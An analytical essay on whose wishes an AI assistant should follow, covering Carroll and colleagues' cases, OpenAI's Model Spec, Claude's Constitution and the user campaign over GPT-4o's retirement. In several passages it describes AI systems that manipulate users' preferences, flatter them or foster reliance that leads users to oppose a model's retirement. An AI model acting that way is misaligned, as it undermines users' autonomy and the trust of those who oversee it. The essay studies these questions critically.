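Ignoring every wish that the system produced would rule out some influence that many people would approve of. Carroll and colleagues give a second example with the same scores as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on the sofa, and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. If it does, she exercises, feels energetic and wants it to nudge her in future, even when she is tired. Many people who would object to converting Bob would approve of nudging Diana, although some would call it paternalistic. No rule based only on the scores can allow one and forbid the other.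 A fuller model could record that the conspiracy theories were false, but somebody would still have to decide how much that matters.

Carroll and colleagues also consider a rule that the system may act only when every version of the person would judge themselves at least as well off as with no system. This rule would protect Bob, but it would also leave Diana on the sofa and prevent a therapy chatbot from challenging anyone whose present self objects. It is therefore too cautious for systems that people use to change themselves.

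### Five answers and their hardest cases

Carroll and colleagues begin with a woman called Alice, who for health reasons asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and help her order fast food.

Following Alice's *present wish* treats her as an adult. She is the one who will eat the meal, and she may have good reasons for changing her mind. But a present wish has much less authority if the system produced it. In a longer version of the story, the assistant learns that soothing Alice's worries keeps her happier than encouraging healthy habits, and she ends up truly satisfied with a poor diet.

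One reason to follow her *earlier wish* is that the assistant had not yet influenced it. People also bind themselves on purpose, as gamblers do when they ask a casino to turn them away. But an earlier wish can be the worse one. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns the initial preferences of a man who approves of his own unhealthy thinking. It might keep encouraging that thinking even if he would otherwise have come to question it. A waiting period seems a sensible compromise for Alice. The assistant could refuse tonight and lift the ban tomorrow if she still wants it to.

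A *considered wish* is what someone would want if they were better informed and thinking clearly. Telling a customer that a television lacks 8K resolution serves their considered wish, even if the news is unwelcome. In harder cases, someone has to guess what the better-informed person would want. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 version of the idea involves people who know more and think faster, and Roderick Firth's "ideal observer" of 1952 is omniscient. No such people exist, so nobody can check the guess by asking one. A company that does the guessing may also be biased toward concluding that its customers would want whatever is cheapest to provide.

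A *pooled vote* suits decisions whose effects people share, such as how much traffic a street should carry, and it can include residents who don't use the app. It works least well for a minority with a great need, like the student whose place at college depends on hearing about the Pell Grant. The system can also still influence how people vote. If the system has converted 60 out of 100 people to a conspiracy theory, a majority will vote to see more of it.

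Published rules don't change with every click, and people can quote them against the company that wrote them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), about its public guide to how its models should behave, argues that a written target helps people tell whether a behaviour is a bug or a feature. Rules work badly in cases their writers did not foresee. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Anthropic intends its chatbot to behave, warns against requiring it always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations. Following that rule when it doesn't help the person could teach the model to care more about protecting itself than about them. Whoever writes the rules also has to decide whose wishes to include.

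The five answers conflict less if each is used where it fits best. Present wishes should usually govern a person's own conversation, within any limits the person set in advance. Considered wishes are most useful for deciding which ratings to learn from, since a developer can ask people again once they know how the advice turned out. When other people are affected, the decision should go to a vote or some other public process, and everyone can learn from published rules which standard applies where. This division doesn't settle what to do about a present wish the system helped to create.

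### What OpenAI and Anthropic have written

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (version of 27 October 2025) aims to maximise users' autonomy as far as is safe and feasible. It uses a "chain of command" to settle conflicts between instructions. Some of its rules are fixed, and neither users nor the developers who build on OpenAI's models can override them. These rules mostly forbid help with serious harm or illegal acts. The rest are defaults, so if a user asks ChatGPT to make fun of them, for example, it should usually do so despite a default against abuse.

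The defaults partly reflect the difference between instructions and evidence. The model may adapt its tone to hints in the conversation, but it should depart from truthfulness and objectivity only if someone explicitly tells it to. A user who responds warmly to agreement hasn't given the model permission to change what it says about the facts. The Spec covers intended behaviour and deliberately leaves out the details of training, so it doesn't specify how much a thumbs-up should count in training. Training can make a model more flattering even if the rules forbid it, as happened with ChatGPT in April 2025.

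OpenAI also doesn't want its models to obey only the instructions they judge good for society. It argues that training them to do so would mean the company decides moral questions for everybody. That is a good reason to have few fixed rules, but OpenAI still has to write them. The public can send comments and any employee can propose a change, but a group inside the company makes the final decision.

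Anthropic relies more on the model's judgment. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that clear rules are more predictable and make violations easier to spot, but they expect good judgment to work better in new situations. They use the term "principals" for those whose instructions count, namely Anthropic, the businesses that build on Claude and the users. Claude is also supposed to consider the interests of people who have no power to instruct it, which deals with the first problem in the simple argument.

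Askell and colleagues want Claude to consider users' immediate requests, deeper goals, unstated preferences, autonomy and long-term wellbeing. If a programmer wants a bug fixed in a way that Claude thinks is unwise, Claude can object but should then try to fix it their way. They consider reliance on Claude acceptable if it is the kind a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but someone who has said they want to improve probably does. If a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support.

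This standard is based on the person's considered wishes, and its weakness is that Claude must guess what those are, sometimes from a few messages. OpenAI chose a firmer rule. *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts* quotes OpenAI's Jason Wolfe announcing a new section of the Spec, "Respect real-world ties", which is meant to avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance. The section is "root-level", the highest level of authority, so users cannot switch it off. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* explains that the company also added emotional reliance to its standard safety testing for new models. A fixed rule is easier to test, but it could frustrate a housebound person who has thought carefully about relying on a chatbot and still wants to.

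Anthropic and OpenAI both reject the idea that more use means a better product. Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. OpenAI says it intends to optimise answers for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". Someone has to decide what counts as "non-beneficial", for example whether three hours a night with a chatbot benefits a lonely user.

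### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI had to make such a decision about GPT-4o. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, until GPT-5 replaced it on 7 August 2025. OpenAI removed GPT-4o for most users at the same time, then restored it within days after they protested. Only paying subscribers got it back, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, two weeks after announcing the date.

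Users campaigned under the hashtag #keep4o to keep the model. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from the first protest. About 27 percent expressed attachment to the model, for example as a companion, and 13 percent described depending on it for work. One user called it "my partner in my creative business" and said losing it without notice was a huge blow. Others objected mainly to losing the choice. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to", one wrote, and another compared OpenAI to a tyrannical parent snatching away a child's plate.

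Wu collected a much larger set of 61,846 posts in 38 languages, from August 2025 to March 2026, and sorted them with a small OpenAI model. About 22,900 posts gave an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing the changes, and each could fall under one or two headings.

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust and continuity of a relationship | 37% |
| Style and quality of its answers | 31% |
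| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28% |
| Wider public value or ethics | 25% |
| Personal support and shared history | 11% |

These figures describe a campaign, not ChatGPT's users in general. The posts Lai studied came from only 381 accounts, and the accounts in Wu's collection posted almost ten times each on average. The figures do show that the campaign was about more than affection for a chatbot.

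When it announced GPT-4o's retirement, OpenAI (2026) said it had earlier restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to move work such as brainstorming and preferred its warmth. The company said it had since used their feedback to improve the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and to add controls for warmth and enthusiasm. It reported that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day and said retiring it would let the company concentrate on the models most people used. OpenAI acknowledged that losing GPT-4o would frustrate some users.

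The 0.1 percent figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because it partly reflects what OpenAI offered. GPT-4o was no longer the default, and free users could not select it. If one user in 20 could select it, 0.1 percent of all users would be 2 percent of those who could. From September 2025, ChatGPT could also switch to another model when a conversation became sensitive or emotional, whichever model the user had picked. Even so, 2 percent is a small minority, and a company can't run every old model forever.

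OpenAI's announcement did not present GPT-4o's retirement as a safety measure. But Wu notes that OpenAI had elsewhere listed less "unhealthy" emotional reliance as an improvement of GPT-5 over GPT-4o, and that a member of its technical staff had publicly called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned". If reliance was the real reason, it is odd that OpenAI kept offering the model to subscribers for six months. Perhaps OpenAI withdrew it gradually to be kinder to people who depended on it, but then OpenAI should have told them so.

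It is harder to decide whether users' wish to keep GPT-4o should count if GPT-4o helped to create it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its retirement, which would make their attachment a safety problem in itself. This is plausible for a model trained partly on users' approval. Taken too far, however, the argument would let a company dismiss any complaint by treating stronger objections as evidence of greater manipulation.

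The three standards from Derek's case don't easily resolve the case of GPT-4o. Before people had used it, they presumably wanted a good assistant, and its successors can satisfy that wish. During the campaign, many of them badly wanted to keep this particular model. A year later, some may be content with a newer one, but the newer model will have influenced that judgment too, so OpenAI can't treat their contentment as proof that it was right. Keeping GPT-4o would not have been neutral either, because it would have prolonged whatever influence the model had.

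It is more useful to ask what each wish rests on. If a designer says that GPT-4o produced better drafts, OpenAI can test that, for instance by having the designer compare unlabelled drafts from both models. Someone who wants GPT-4o because it always takes their side has a weaker case, especially if they don't know that it tends to flatter. A blind test would not settle the matter for people who value continuity with one particular model, just as a perfect copy of a wedding ring might not satisfy the owner of the original. Arguments about fair notice don't depend on attachment. Of the posts in Wu's collection that appealed to users' rights, about a third gave no other reason.

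These users, as people giving instructions, had a good claim to choose among the models on offer, but not to make OpenAI run one indefinitely. They also provided evidence that GPT-5 was worse for some of their purposes, and OpenAI says it acted on that. GPT-4o's flattery may have harmed some members of the public, who were unlikely to join a campaign to keep it. On balance, OpenAI was entitled to retire the model, but two weeks' notice was too short for people who had built their work or their evenings around it. A longer period with a fixed end date, and an honest account of the concerns about reliance, would have been a small burden on OpenAI by comparison.

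OpenAI at first kept GPT-4o available through its API, which lets programmers connect their own software to its models. But Wu found that the most recent fixed version in the API dated from November 2024. The API version that followed ChatGPT's later updates disappeared on 17 February, four days after the retirement. Users who moved to a successor could also lose it. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* records that the company removed GPT-5.1, one of the two models it had adapted in response to their feedback, from ChatGPT on 11 March.
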